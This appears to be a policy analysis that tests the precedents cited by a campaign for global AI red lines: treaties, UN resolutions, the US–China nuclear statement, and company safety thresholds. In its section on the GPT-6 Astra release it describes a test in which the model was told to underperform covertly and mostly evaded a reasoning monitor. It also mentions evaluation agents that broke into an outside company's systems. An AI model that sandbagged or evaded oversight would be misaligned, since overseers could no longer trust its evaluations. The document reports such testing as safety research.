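The text may still have been useful. Nobody knows how much further surveillance would have spread without it, and officials sometimes borrow the wording of soft law for a national bill years later. The campaign cites the recommendation as evidence that states can agree on limits, but a sceptic could conclude from the same record that 193 governments may have accepted the sentence because it required nothing of them.

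### Whether the treaty "includes a moratorium"

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, is best known for the European Convention on Human Rights. Its AI treaty, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law, is legally binding on countries that ratify it, unlike the UNESCO recommendation. According to TRT World's *Council of Europe adopts first global treaty on Artificial Intelligence*, the 46 members spent two years drafting it with the EU and 11 other states, including the United States. Foreign ministers adopted it in May 2024, and it opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024.

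Advocates disagree about whether the Council of Europe convention contains a moratorium. In their OECD.AI article, *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, the campaigners claim it does, but Randolph and Rotenberg wrote that it only urges countries to consider one. Under Article 16 of the certified text (Council of Europe, 2024), which covers risk management, each party "shall assess the need for a moratorium or ban or other appropriate measures" for certain uses of AI where it considers them incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

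The OECD.AI article is therefore wrong. The treaty contains no moratorium and does not list any use that deserves one. Randolph and Rotenberg were much closer, although "urges" is slightly too weak, because "shall assess" is an obligation. Their organisation, CAIDP, was more exact in its summary, *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024), which explains that parties will have to assess whether they need a moratorium, a ban or another measure.

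Suppose the treaty is in force, and police in a country that has ratified it want to scan every face in the main railway stations.

1. The government has to identify and assess the risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, taking account of how severe and how likely they are.
2. It decides for itself whether this use is incompatible with them. If it concludes that the scanning is compatible, the clause on bans does not require anything more.
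3. If it finds the scanning incompatible, it must assess whether to impose a moratorium, a ban or something else. It could decide that a judge's warrant for each search is enough.
4. Within two years of joining, it must report on how it has applied the treaty to the Conference of the Parties, a meeting of all the countries that have joined.

The Conference may discuss the report and make recommendations on how to interpret the treaty. It cannot order a ban or fine anyone, and countries that disagree about what the treaty means must settle the dispute by negotiation or other peaceful means. The treaty requires more supervision within each country. Each party must have an independent body with enough powers and expertise to oversee compliance, and must give people whose rights an AI system has violated an effective way to complain.

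A defender of the campaign's reading could rely instead on Article 4, which requires each party to keep its AI activities consistent with its human rights obligations. If a use can never be consistent with them, a party that allows it breaks the treaty, whatever it concluded under Article 16. This legal argument is reasonable, and perhaps the best one available for treating the convention as a red line. But the prohibition would come from existing human rights law, to which the treaty adds only procedure, and a court or government would still have to establish case by case that the use breaches that law.

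The Global Call's FAQ describes the convention more carefully than the OECD.AI article does. It cites the convention for "binding rules" on compatibility with human rights and does not claim that the convention contains a ban. It also notes that the convention "does not regulate technology and is essentially technology-neutral". This is a concession, because the campaign wants rules on how particular kinds of AI behave.

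### Security services, laboratories and companies

The convention's exclusions resemble those in the EU AI Act. It does not cover national defence, and parties do not have to apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, on the understanding that those activities still respect international law and democratic institutions. Intelligence services are among the most likely operators of mass surveillance, so a government can keep its most intrusive programmes outside the treaty. In the preamble, the signatories oppose using AI for repression, "including through arbitrary or unlawful surveillance", but a preamble helps lawyers interpret a treaty and does not itself create duties.

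The convention also excludes research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could itself interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Like the AI Act, it would probably not cover a model that copied itself during an internal test. Parties must still, as appropriate, exchange information about significant effects of AI on human rights, including risks that have arisen in research. A government that learned of an alarming laboratory result might therefore have to tell other parties, even though the treaty would not require it to stop the work.

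The negotiators left governments the most choice over how to cover private companies. The treaty applies directly to public authorities and to contractors acting for them. For all other companies, each party must "address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the treaty's purpose, and must declare whether it will do so by applying the treaty's principles and obligations to them or by taking "other appropriate measures". It may change its declaration at any time. CAIDP attributes this choice to differences between legal systems around the world. In *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, a legal analysis from Lund University, Stoyanova argues that the setting in which states negotiated the treaty affected how it covers both companies and public authorities.

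The convention's effect on a frontier developer depends almost entirely on the developer's own government. One country could write the convention's principles into law for every AI company on its territory, while another could declare that its existing consumer and discrimination laws are appropriate measures. The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* (2024) adds that the convention "does not expressly regulate the economic and market aspects" of AI. The convention therefore offers little basis for a limit on AI capabilities.

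### Signatures and ratifications

In the FAQ, the organisers write that the convention establishes binding rules "for its signatories". This is wrong, because signing the treaty does not bind a state to carry it out. A signatory is bound only once it has ratified, accepted or approved the treaty and the treaty has entered into force. The treaty enters into force on the first day of the month after three months have passed since five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, ratified, accepted or approved it.

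Newsbeast's *Το Ευρωκοινοβούλιο υπερψήφισε την πρώτη διεθνή, νομικά δεσμευτική συνθήκη*, a Greek news report, lists the EU, the United States, Israel, Japan and Canada among the convention's signatories. Ukraine has also signed. The convention's best feature as a precedent is that its signatories extend well beyond Europe and include the United States, which has the most frontier developers. But the US signed under the Biden administration, and its signature does not commit it to apply the treaty.

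Ratification has been slow. In 2025 the European Commission proposed that the EU join the convention, in a draft decision reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2025)265* (2025). The European Parliament then consented by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to Sud.ua's Ukrainian report *Європа вводить обов’язкові правила для державних органів щодо штучного інтелекту*. The EU's governments still had to give final approval.

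El Español's *La UE cambia las normas* (May 2026) said in its introduction that Spain had ratified the Council of Europe convention, but its main text said the EU had. It also wrongly said that the convention prohibits mass surveillance, so it is weak evidence on legal details. Even if both Spain and the EU have ratified, those are only two of the five ratifications needed, and only Spain's counts towards the three that must come from Council of Europe member states. As of early October 2026, the campaign would be unwise to present the convention as law in force.

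Only Council of Europe members, the EU and the states that helped draft the treaty may sign it, so China cannot. Once the treaty is in force, the Council of Europe could invite China to accede, but only if every existing party agreed. This is a serious limitation for a campaign that needs both the United States and China, and more European ratifications would not remove it.

EU countries would also gain few new rules from joining. In their dealings with one another, they apply EU law to matters the treaty covers, so their list of bans remains the one in the AI Act.

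### The General Assembly resolution of March 2024

On 21 March 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI by consensus. It covers more countries than either the UNESCO recommendation or the Council of Europe convention, but the Global Call's FAQ does not list it. The United States sponsored the resolution, and more than 120 countries, including China, co-sponsored it. It calls on states not to use, or to stop using, any AI system that is "impossible to operate in compliance with international human rights law" or creates undue risks for people's rights.

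Randolph and Rotenberg cited the UN resolution as evidence of American leadership. They quoted Linda Thomas-Greenfield, then the US ambassador to the UN, who urged the world to "govern this technology rather than have it govern us". They also credited an earlier appeal by Michelle Bachelet, the former UN human rights chief, with influencing the UNESCO recommendation. By their account, she called in 2019 for a ban on AI systems that fail to comply with international human rights norms. The resolution uses much the same test, so a UN official's demand reached a text that no UN member blocked, which is the kind of progress the campaign hopes for.

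The resolution supports the claim of worldwide agreement better than the UNESCO sentence does, because the United States sponsored the text and China added its name to it. "Cease" is also a stronger instruction than "should not be used", because it implies that some systems already in use will have to be withdrawn.

The General Assembly resolution has no greater legal force, since resolutions of this kind do not bind states, and it covers only non-military AI. It names no system or practice that states should stop using. The first test is also very hard to meet, because almost any general-purpose model can be operated lawfully. The same model that could help someone plan an attack can also translate a recipe. "Undue risks" could in principle cover a model with dangerous capabilities, but each government decides which risks are undue. The call also concerns only the use of AI systems, so it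 does not extend to building them.

### Wide agreement and legal obligation

The UNESCO recommendation shows that nearly every government outside the United States was willing to disapprove of two uses of AI by name, provided that it did not have to define them or change anything. The General Assembly resolution shows that the United States and China could both support the principle that some AI systems should not be used, as long as it did not identify them. Both texts have wide support but impose no obligations. Campaigners can fairly quote them to a government that claims the idea of AI red lines is foreign to diplomacy.

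Dozens of governments negotiated the Council of Europe convention, which sets legal duties on AI. It requires governments to consider bans but contains no list of prohibitions, so they decide for themselves what to ban. The duties bind a country only after it has ratified the convention and the convention has entered into force.

The convention's provisions for later agreements, reporting and oversight may be more useful to negotiators than its wording on moratoriums. Its preamble states that "further instruments" on specific issues may supplement it. A group of parties could in principle agree on a short list of banned uses in such an instrument, and copy the convention's system of reports and national oversight bodies. That would probably be easier than amending the convention, because an amendment takes effect only after every party has accepted it. The new agreement would still leave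 out China, and negotiators would have to reopen the exclusions for defence, national security and research before it could cover the frontier systems that the Global Call is concerned with.

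## The US–China statement on human control of nuclear weapons

At a meeting in Lima on 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This gives campaigners one precedent that the United States and China made directly with each other. China cannot sign the Council of Europe convention, and the United States was outside UNESCO when its members adopted the AI recommendation.

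The statement is valuable to campaigners because no global limit on frontier AI would achieve much without the United States and China, and because a mistaken nuclear launch would be a catastrophe for both. Campaigners can cite it as a limit on AI that both countries have accepted when diplomats doubt that the two would ever agree to one.

### What the two governments published

Each government published a summary, or readout, of the meeting. In the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), the leaders "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". China's foreign ministry used the same words in its English version, but with "stressed" instead of "affirmed". *Chinese, U.S. readouts of Xi-Biden meeting in Lima*, from the newsletter Pekingnology, puts the two side by side.

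Officials almost certainly agreed on this sentence in advance, because the rest of what the two governments wrote about AI differs. The White House reported that the leaders also saw a need to address the risks of AI systems, improve AI safety and develop military AI prudently. The Chinese ministry left out all three points. Claims that the meeting produced a broader agreement on AI safety therefore rely on the American account alone.

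Neither government mentioned AI in its sentence on nuclear weapons. Both placed the sentence in a passage on AI, so the meaning is clear enough, but neither specified what an AI system may not do. The Chinese ministry's readout used the term "red lines" for four subjects on which Xi told Biden that nobody must challenge China: Taiwan, democracy and human rights, China's political system, and its right to development.

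Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters that the two countries had never made such a statement before. In the White House's *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), he called it an important step on AI safety and risk. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, described the statement as the one notable development in an American readout that otherwise largely repeated the previous year's.

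### Launch decisions and the rest of command and control

The FAQ for the Global Call for AI Red Lines describes the statement three times, each time differently. Its list of existing red lines says both leaders agreed that AI should "never make decisions over the use of nuclear weapons", which is a fair paraphrase, though firmer than the original. Another answer says the two countries have agreed that humans should control nuclear weapons. This is a looser paraphrase, since controlling a weapon also includes moving it and choosing its targets.

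One possible red line the organisers give as an example would prohibit delegating to AI "nuclear launch authority, or critical command-and-control decisions". They describe this as "a principle already agreed upon by the US and China", but neither readout supports the part about command and control.

Nuclear command and control involves much more than the order to fire. In RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus*, an analysis from a Singapore school of international studies, Mennesson and Harjani describe a set of connected systems for monitoring, planning, making decisions, managing forces and carrying out orders. Imagine a country that has introduced AI throughout these systems and then receives a warning of an attack:

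1. A model compares satellite and radar data and classifies what it detects as incoming missiles.
2. A second model estimates where they will land and how many minutes remain.
3. Planning software ranks the possible responses and recommends one.
4. The president chooses a response and gives the order.
5. Software assigns targets and transmits the order to the forces.

The sentence agreed in Lima covers only the fourth step, so the country could automate the other four and still truthfully claim that a human had made the decision. But if the first model misclassified a satellite launch as an attack, the president would be deciding based on false information. Such errors are plausible, according to Mennesson and Harjani, because developers have little real data on nuclear crises with which to train or test a model, and an adversary could tamper with the data they do have. Officers under pressure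 may also trust a recommendation because it looks objective.

Letting AI make critical decisions in the first three steps would therefore cross the FAQ's red line without breaking Biden and Xi's commitment.

Even the fourth step is ambiguous, because neither government defined "human control". A president who has three minutes to approve a computer's recommendation is in control in some sense. A leader who switches on a system that will retaliate automatically if the capital is destroyed could also claim to be in control, having made the decision in advance. The readouts give no way to tell whether either arrangement would be acceptable.

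### A political commitment, and the older Western one

The Lima statement is a political commitment by two heads of state, recorded in two press releases. It has no treaty text, no definitions, no means of verification and no other parties. Neither country's legislature approved it. Biden had about two months left in office, and a later president could abandon the commitment without giving notice.

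Verification would be difficult to add. Mennesson and Harjani note that governments design nuclear command systems to be isolated and opaque. Few would let a rival inspect the software, because anyone who understood it well enough to confirm that a human was in control might also learn how to disrupt it.

The United States, the United Kingdom and France had already pledged in 2022 to keep humans in control of nuclear decisions. At a press briefing in May 2024, the State Department official Paul Dean said that the US would welcome the same pledge from China and Russia, according to GZERO Media's *Keep the nuclear codes away from that robot*. China joined the United States in the Lima statement six months later.

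The pledge by the three Western powers is wider than Biden and Xi's. It requires human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons. "Informing" would cover at least some of the warning and planning in the example above, and "executing" would cover the transmission of the order. The FAQ's claim about command and control is therefore roughly right for the United States but unsupported for China, whose agreement is what makes the precedent valuable.

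The organisers could easily fix this by citing the Lima statement for launch decisions and the Western pledge for the rest of command and control. The corrected version would be less impressive, because agreement among three allies is weak evidence of what rivals will accept.

### The Trump administration and the 2026 dialogue

The Trump administration has kept the Western pledge. In October 2025, the US joined a statement at the UN, published as France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), in which the three governments repeated their "long-standing commitment" in almost the original words. They did not mention the agreement with China.

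It is less clear whether the US–China agreement still holds. Donald Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026 and at the White House in September. In the FAQ, the campaign's organisers write only that the two presidents discussed "the need for guardrails on AI" at a summit in 2026. That description is vague, and discussing guardrails does not renew a specific promise about nuclear weapons.

The two governments agreed to more at the September meeting: a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, and a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. The White House said the dialogue would meet by November, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. It did not say when the channel would start, which incidents would justify using it, or what each side would have to disclose, according to the Greek technology site InfoCom's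 *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026).

The Americans call the talks the US–China Super Intelligence Dialogue, using Trump's preferred term. Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry, called them an intergovernmental dialogue on artificial intelligence and said that the UN should have the central role in governing AI. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent suggested the talks could cover AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups. These topics are closer to the Global Call's concerns about frontier models than the Lima statement was, but Bessent was only proposing them for discussion, and he did not include nuclear command.

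The incident channel only helps governments respond once something has gone wrong, so it is also not a red line. Experts interviewed in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected it to handle cases such as an AI agent breaking into foreign websites or an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said each country would first need rules requiring its companies to report serious incidents. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution argued that news of any incident affecting nuclear command and control should quickly reach both leaders.

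Such a hotline could prevent a war. If an AI agent built by an American company got into a Chinese military network, a prompt explanation might stop Chinese officers from treating the intrusion as the start of an attack. The hotline would not oblige either country to keep AI out of its own command systems.

By 11 November 2026, it was still unclear whether the promised exchange had taken place. That day, the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) quoted Bessent as saying that the two countries had begun by establishing the dialogue. He expected them to go on to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology".

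That phrase is the closest the Trump administration has come to the Lima principle in connection with the new dialogue. But Bessent was speaking about AI in general, and governments can compare best practices without giving anything up.

### The General Assembly vote

In 2025 Mexico led an attempt to turn the principle into a text for all countries. The resulting resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), takes note of China and the United States' affirmation in Lima and urges "other similar explicit declarations". Governments were using the statement as a precedent, much as the campaigners do. This is among the best evidence that the precedent argument can work in diplomacy, although the resolution concerns only nuclear weapons and does not mention the Global Call.

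The Assembly then went beyond what Biden and Xi had agreed. Its resolution, which is not legally binding, "demands" human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. It also urges nuclear-weapon states that have not done so to publish policies confirming that such systems will not initiate decisions on nuclear use by themselves. The United Nations' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025) records that Mexico's delegate, presenting the draft, assured other governments that it would cost nothing and create no new mechanism.

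The First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved the draft by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions, according to Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*. The full Assembly adopted it on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, again with 44 abstentions. No nuclear-armed state voted for the resolution, including the United States and China, whose statement it cites. The United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, North Korea and Israel voted against it, while China, India and Pakistan abstained. The United Nations listed the other three opponents as Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic.

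Seven of them gave reasons. The three Western powers explained their vote jointly, and India's explanation is in an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025). RSIS reported the reasons given by Russia, China and Pakistan.

| Country | Vote | Reasons |
|---|---|---|
| United States, United Kingdom, France | Against | The text does not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits of AI |
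| Russia | Against | The nuclear-weapon states should discuss the subject among themselves first |
| China | Abstained | Similar to those of the other nuclear-weapon states |
| India | Abstained | Humans would decide on nuclear use in any case, but key concepts are unclear, AI might improve command systems, and nobody should stigmatise a whole technology |
| Pakistan | Abstained | The text omits risks outside command systems and overlooks differences in how states run theirs and what they disclose |

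These governments objected to the resolution's text, and perhaps to letting the General Assembly make demands about their nuclear forces at all. None argued that a machine should be allowed to launch nuclear weapons, and the Western powers restated their own pledge in the same paragraph where they rejected the resolution. Mennesson and Harjani infer from the votes that nuclear-armed states wanted to guard against the expectations that even a non-binding resolution can create.

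Some objections deserve to be taken seriously. Japan, which has no nuclear weapons, also abstained because it wanted a better balance between risks and opportunities. Switzerland voted in favour but complained that the text left out what human control means for nuclear weapons in particular and included too little on how AI might reduce the risk of nuclear war. Egypt was less sympathetic to the nuclear powers. Its delegate said they had refused to support the draft even after Mexico made it much less ambitious in search of agreement.

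The US vote also reflected a wider change of policy. The United States supported a broader resolution on military AI in 2024, under Biden, but voted against a similar one in 2025, warning of "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology". In *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, Klare (2025) connects this opposition with Trump's aim of American dominance in AI. An administration with that aim could keep its own nuclear pledge indefinitely and still refuse to put it in a UN text.

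The Assembly placed the nuclear question on its provisional agenda for the session that opened in September 2026. If China switched from abstaining to voting in favor, the campaigners would have better evidence than the Lima readouts, because China would have accepted human control over command systems as a whole.

### What the agreement cost each side

Campaigners can argue that the Lima statement shows rivals agreeing on a red line even when relations are bad. At the same meeting, Biden and Xi disagreed about Taiwan, cyberattacks and American restrictions on technology. China had not previously made this statement with the United States, so Sullivan had some reason to call it progress. After both leaders had made the statement, Mexico could quote it in a resolution that 118 countries supported.

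Sceptics can reply that the two leaders agreed because neither wanted to give up human control of nuclear weapons anyway. The United States had already made a wider pledge with its allies, so the statement required no change from it. Xi had little reason to want a machine to make the most important decision he could face. India's position supports the sceptics, since India says that humans would make the decision but abstained on the resolution.

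The agreement's omissions also support them. The Lima statement doesn't restrict AI in the rest of the command system, where military planners have reasons to want it. Reinhold, Hoffberger-Pippan and colleagues note in *Artificial Intelligence, Non-Proliferation and Disarmament* (2025) that AI there could improve intelligence and situational awareness but carries serious risks of unreliability and cyberattack. When the General Assembly asked for human control over the whole system, the United States voted against and China abstained. Talks on autonomous weapons, which many armed forces want, have likewise stalled.

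The sceptics' explanation fits this record better, but it may understate what the two countries could later have to give up to keep the promise. A country that feared a surprise attack on its leaders might come to see automatic retaliation as its best deterrent, especially if faster missiles left less time for a human to respond. Keeping a person in charge would then mean a military sacrifice. The agreement would become a real test of whether rivals can keep a red line, and neither country could check that the other was keeping it.

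## Company commitments and safety thresholds

Among the precedents cited in the FAQ of the Global Call for AI Red Lines, the companies' commitments and safety frameworks come closest to limits on what frontier models can do. None of these is a law, and the companies can rewrite their own frameworks. They still matter because some include a developer's promise to stop building a model based on what it could do, which is further than any government on the FAQ's list has gone.

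### The Seoul commitments

Sixteen companies announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024. They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI from the United States, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, and Zhipu AI from China. Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, has also signed the Global Call. More companies joined the commitments later, and the campaigners' OECD.AI article, *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, puts the total at 20. Alibaba and DeepSeek, two of China's most important developers, did not sign the commitments.

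Each company promised to set thresholds at which a model's severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". In the extreme case, it would not develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds. Each company also promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

The promise not to develop a model is a capability limit, and American and Chinese companies made it in the same words, which their governments have not done. But the promise includes the exception "unless adequately mitigated", so it is not a red line that holds under any circumstances. A company may still build a model that could help someone make a biological weapon if it thinks its safeguards are good enough.

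The commitments also let each company decide where its thresholds lie, how to test for them and which safeguards are adequate. The company should take advice from trusted outsiders, including its home government where appropriate, but none of them has to approve its decisions. The commitments set no penalty for breaking them.

According to the OECD.AI article, 27 countries and the EU signed a ministerial statement at the same summit, committing to identify thresholds that frontier systems must not cross without effective mitigation. China took part in the summit but did not sign.

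### How OpenAI's cyber threshold works

The organisers quote only one company's rule on when to stop. It comes from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version of the company's policy on severe risks, and concerns models that are very good at cyberattacks. The procedure has six steps:

1. OpenAI decides which capabilities to track. Each must offer a plausible and measurable route to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It tracks cybersecurity, biological and chemical capabilities, and AI self-improvement.
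2. It defines two levels for each. In cybersecurity, a model is at the High level if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks. It is at the Critical level if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help. Devising and carrying out a new kind of attack on such targets, given only a general goal, also counts.
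3. It tests the model. Automated tests come first, each with a score chosen in advance as a sign that the model may have reached the level. Experts may then investigate further. The testers use a version of the model that seldom refuses requests, and treat the result as a minimum.
4. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI's own leaders, reviews the results and judges whether the model has crossed the threshold. No test score settles the matter automatically.
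5. OpenAI adds safeguards. At the High level, they must be in place before release. At the Critical level, OpenAI also needs them during development, and it promises to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.
6. The group recommends whether to go ahead. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision and may do so without the group. OpenAI's board can reverse it.

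OpenAI's promise to halt is narrower than it appears in the FAQ, because it lasts only until OpenAI itself has specified a standard. In 2025 the company described security controls and possible safeguards for the High level but none for the Critical level, and said it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticized even the High standard as "super vague" and said it was unclear how much assurance OpenAI would need before considering its safeguards sufficient.

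OpenAI's thresholds also match the campaign's proposed red lines only in part. The organisers want to prohibit systems that can replicate themselves without authorisation. OpenAI lists autonomous replication among its research categories, which have no High or Critical level, so its promise to halt does not apply. The promise does apply if a model reaches the Critical threshold for self-improvement, for example by fully automating AI research.

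### The release of GPT-6 Astra

The rule got its first test in August 2026, shortly after the July version of the FAQ that quotes it.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model still in development, and paused the work on Astra that did not meet new security controls |
| 18 August | Reported that some Astra training and testing met the controls, while a significant number of tasks remained on hold |
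| 28 August | Restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra |
| 1 September | Designated Astra its first model at the Critical cyber level and judged the safeguards sufficient for release |
| 3 September | Released it as GPT-6 Astra |

The evidence for the Critical designation was strong but not entirely consistent. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety report on the model, describes how the company asked Astra to break into a widely used web browser while human experts supervised but gave no advice. Astra took 29 hours to develop a working attack on a version that lacked some of the usual protections, and another 12 hours to adapt it to the official release. Irregular, an outside security company, had Astra attempt 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. The model solved 86, compared with 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but Irregular saw no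 successful attack on a fully hardened target.

OpenAI could have used Irregular's finding to argue that Astra belonged at the High level, which doesn't require a halt. It chose the stricter label, which is some evidence that a company will apply its own threshold even when that is inconvenient.

eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the standard release of Astra refuses advanced cyber tasks, including writing proof-of-concept exploits. OpenAI at first limited such tasks to a small group of testers. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests meant to trick it into giving forbidden cyber assistance, up from 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also added monitors that can stop the model if it seems to be acting without authorisation. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) notes that these monitors might interrupt legitimate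 work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity.

### Whether OpenAI kept its promise to halt

In August, OpenAI paused only the Astra development activities that fell short of its new controls, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Eleven days later, OpenAI confirmed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that other training and testing of Astra met the requirements.

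OpenAI had also paused some training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks, but it gives a different reason for this than the promised halt. It says it wanted to make its research systems more secure after agents running one of its cyber evaluations broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July. Astra was not involved in the break-in.

OpenAI's best defence rests on the word "specified". On the day it said Astra might be at the Critical level, it also announced isolated test environments, tighter limits on network access, stronger protection for the model's weights and monitoring of everything the model did as an agent. If those measures amounted to a Critical standard, OpenAI had already met the condition for ending the halt and could continue any work that complied. It could also argue that the rule applied only from its formal designation on 1 September,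 when the safeguards were already in place.

The second argument is weak. OpenAI wrote in the framework that models "forecasted to reach" the Critical level should be treated with extreme caution and need additional safeguards, so waiting for a formal designation would defeat the purpose. The first argument is better, but a list of measures announced overnight is a low standard for the most dangerous level in the framework. OpenAI did not specify until 1 September that safeguards for a model like Astra must robustly prevent attackers from misusing it, and rapidly detect and contain harmful actions it takes by itself. By then Astra was almost ready for release, and the large training run had been going again for four days.

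OpenAI had also not updated the framework first, although it had said it expected to. On 18 August it wrote that it "will evolve" the document, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described the rewrite as under way. When OpenAI announced the Critical designation two weeks later, the framework link in its *Path to Astra* still led to the announcement of the 2025 version.

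Whether this was a breach depends on when OpenAI specified a Critical standard, and its August and September posts do not give a date. OpenAI seems to have changed the rule in practice before it changed the text. The FAQ quotes a promise to halt, but OpenAI applied something closer to a permit system, in which work that met the new controls continued and the rest waited.

OpenAI estimated that the new monitoring used about 20 per cent as much computing power as the activity being monitored. In November, it wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it was holding back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. It now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before public release. The threshold and the July break-in together slowed OpenAI down, though it is hard to tell how much of the delay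 each caused.

The release also exposed a technical weakness in every rule of this kind. A threshold only works if tests reveal what a model can do, and a model might deliberately underperform. OpenAI told Astra to answer some questions about dangerous knowledge incorrectly on purpose and to hide that it was doing so. A monitor reading the model's written reasoning caught fewer than 11 per cent of the deliberate mistakes, compared with nearly all of those made by GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that if Astra tried to underperform covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably". Astra did this because its testers told it to, so the result isn't evidence that it cheated on the cyber tests. But an international inspector relying on the same kind of test would have the same problem.

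### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic made a similar promise before OpenAI did. In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, it promised to pause training more powerful models if it could not put the necessary safeguards in place in time. The third version, in force since 24 February 2026, no longer contains that promise. Anthropic would still consider a delay if it had a significant lead over its competitors, but would not stop alone while others were level or ahead.

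Anthropic's main reason for replacing the pledge was competition. It argued that if one careful developer pauses while the rest continue, the least careful developers set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said that unilateral commitments made little sense when competitors were racing ahead. Anthropic also said that the science of testing had not produced the clear answers it had hoped for in 2023, and that the political climate had turned against regulation. It promised instead to publish safety goals and regular reports on the risks of its models.

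In critics' view, the company that had done most to establish the idea of a pause was abandoning it just as models were becoming dangerous enough for it to matter. Chris Painter of METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, welcomed the promised reports but worried that without fixed thresholds, danger could grow gradually, with no single moment at which anyone had to raise the alarm.

Anthropic's argument is reasonable for a single company, but the critics are right that the change weakens the precedent. Five months later, the organisers still cited the Responsible Scaling Policy in the FAQ as an example of red lines that companies have begun to put into practice, without mentioning that Anthropic had dropped the promise to pause.

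InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Anthropic later delayed the initial training of new advanced models by six weeks, a decision the company said was unrelated to any security incident. A company can evidently pause without having promised to, though it can also withdraw a promise to pause.

### The Pentagon contract

In the same week that Anthropic changed its policy, it refused to drop two other limits from its $200 million contract with the US Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. The contract barred the use of Claude models for mass surveillance within the United States and for fully autonomous weapons, but the department wanted to use them for any lawful purpose. The organisers cite the refusal in the FAQ as a sign of progress, and add that more than a thousand Google and OpenAI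 employees signed an open letter urging their own companies to uphold the same limits.

In response, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, declared the company a risk to the military supply chain, a measure meant for suppliers that a hostile power might use for sabotage. Anthropic challenged the decision in court. The dispute did not end all of Anthropic's government work. A headline in Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* refers to a new agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for federal agencies, "despite Pentagon blacklist".

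The department's officials said they had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or weapons without human oversight. They objected to a supplier deciding what the armed forces may do with a product they have bought. Many people who support limits on both could agree with that objection, since voters can remove a government but have no say in Anthropic's contracts.

The case is less helpful to the campaign as a precedent than the FAQ implies. Both limits are contract terms set by one company, and they restrict how a model is used, so they are not evidence of whether anyone would restrict a model's capabilities. They do show that a frontier developer will give up revenue and risk a conflict with its own government to keep a red line. But the campaign has to persuade governments, and the most important one punished the company for insisting on limits that resemble two of the campaign's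 own examples. The organisers mention the company's refusal in the FAQ but omit the punishment.

### From voluntary thresholds to binding ones

The organisers write in the FAQ that the definitions of critical capabilities in company frameworks "would need to be harmonized and strengthened". They propose that governments turn the companies' pledges into shared thresholds, which governments could then write into regulation and public purchasing rules.

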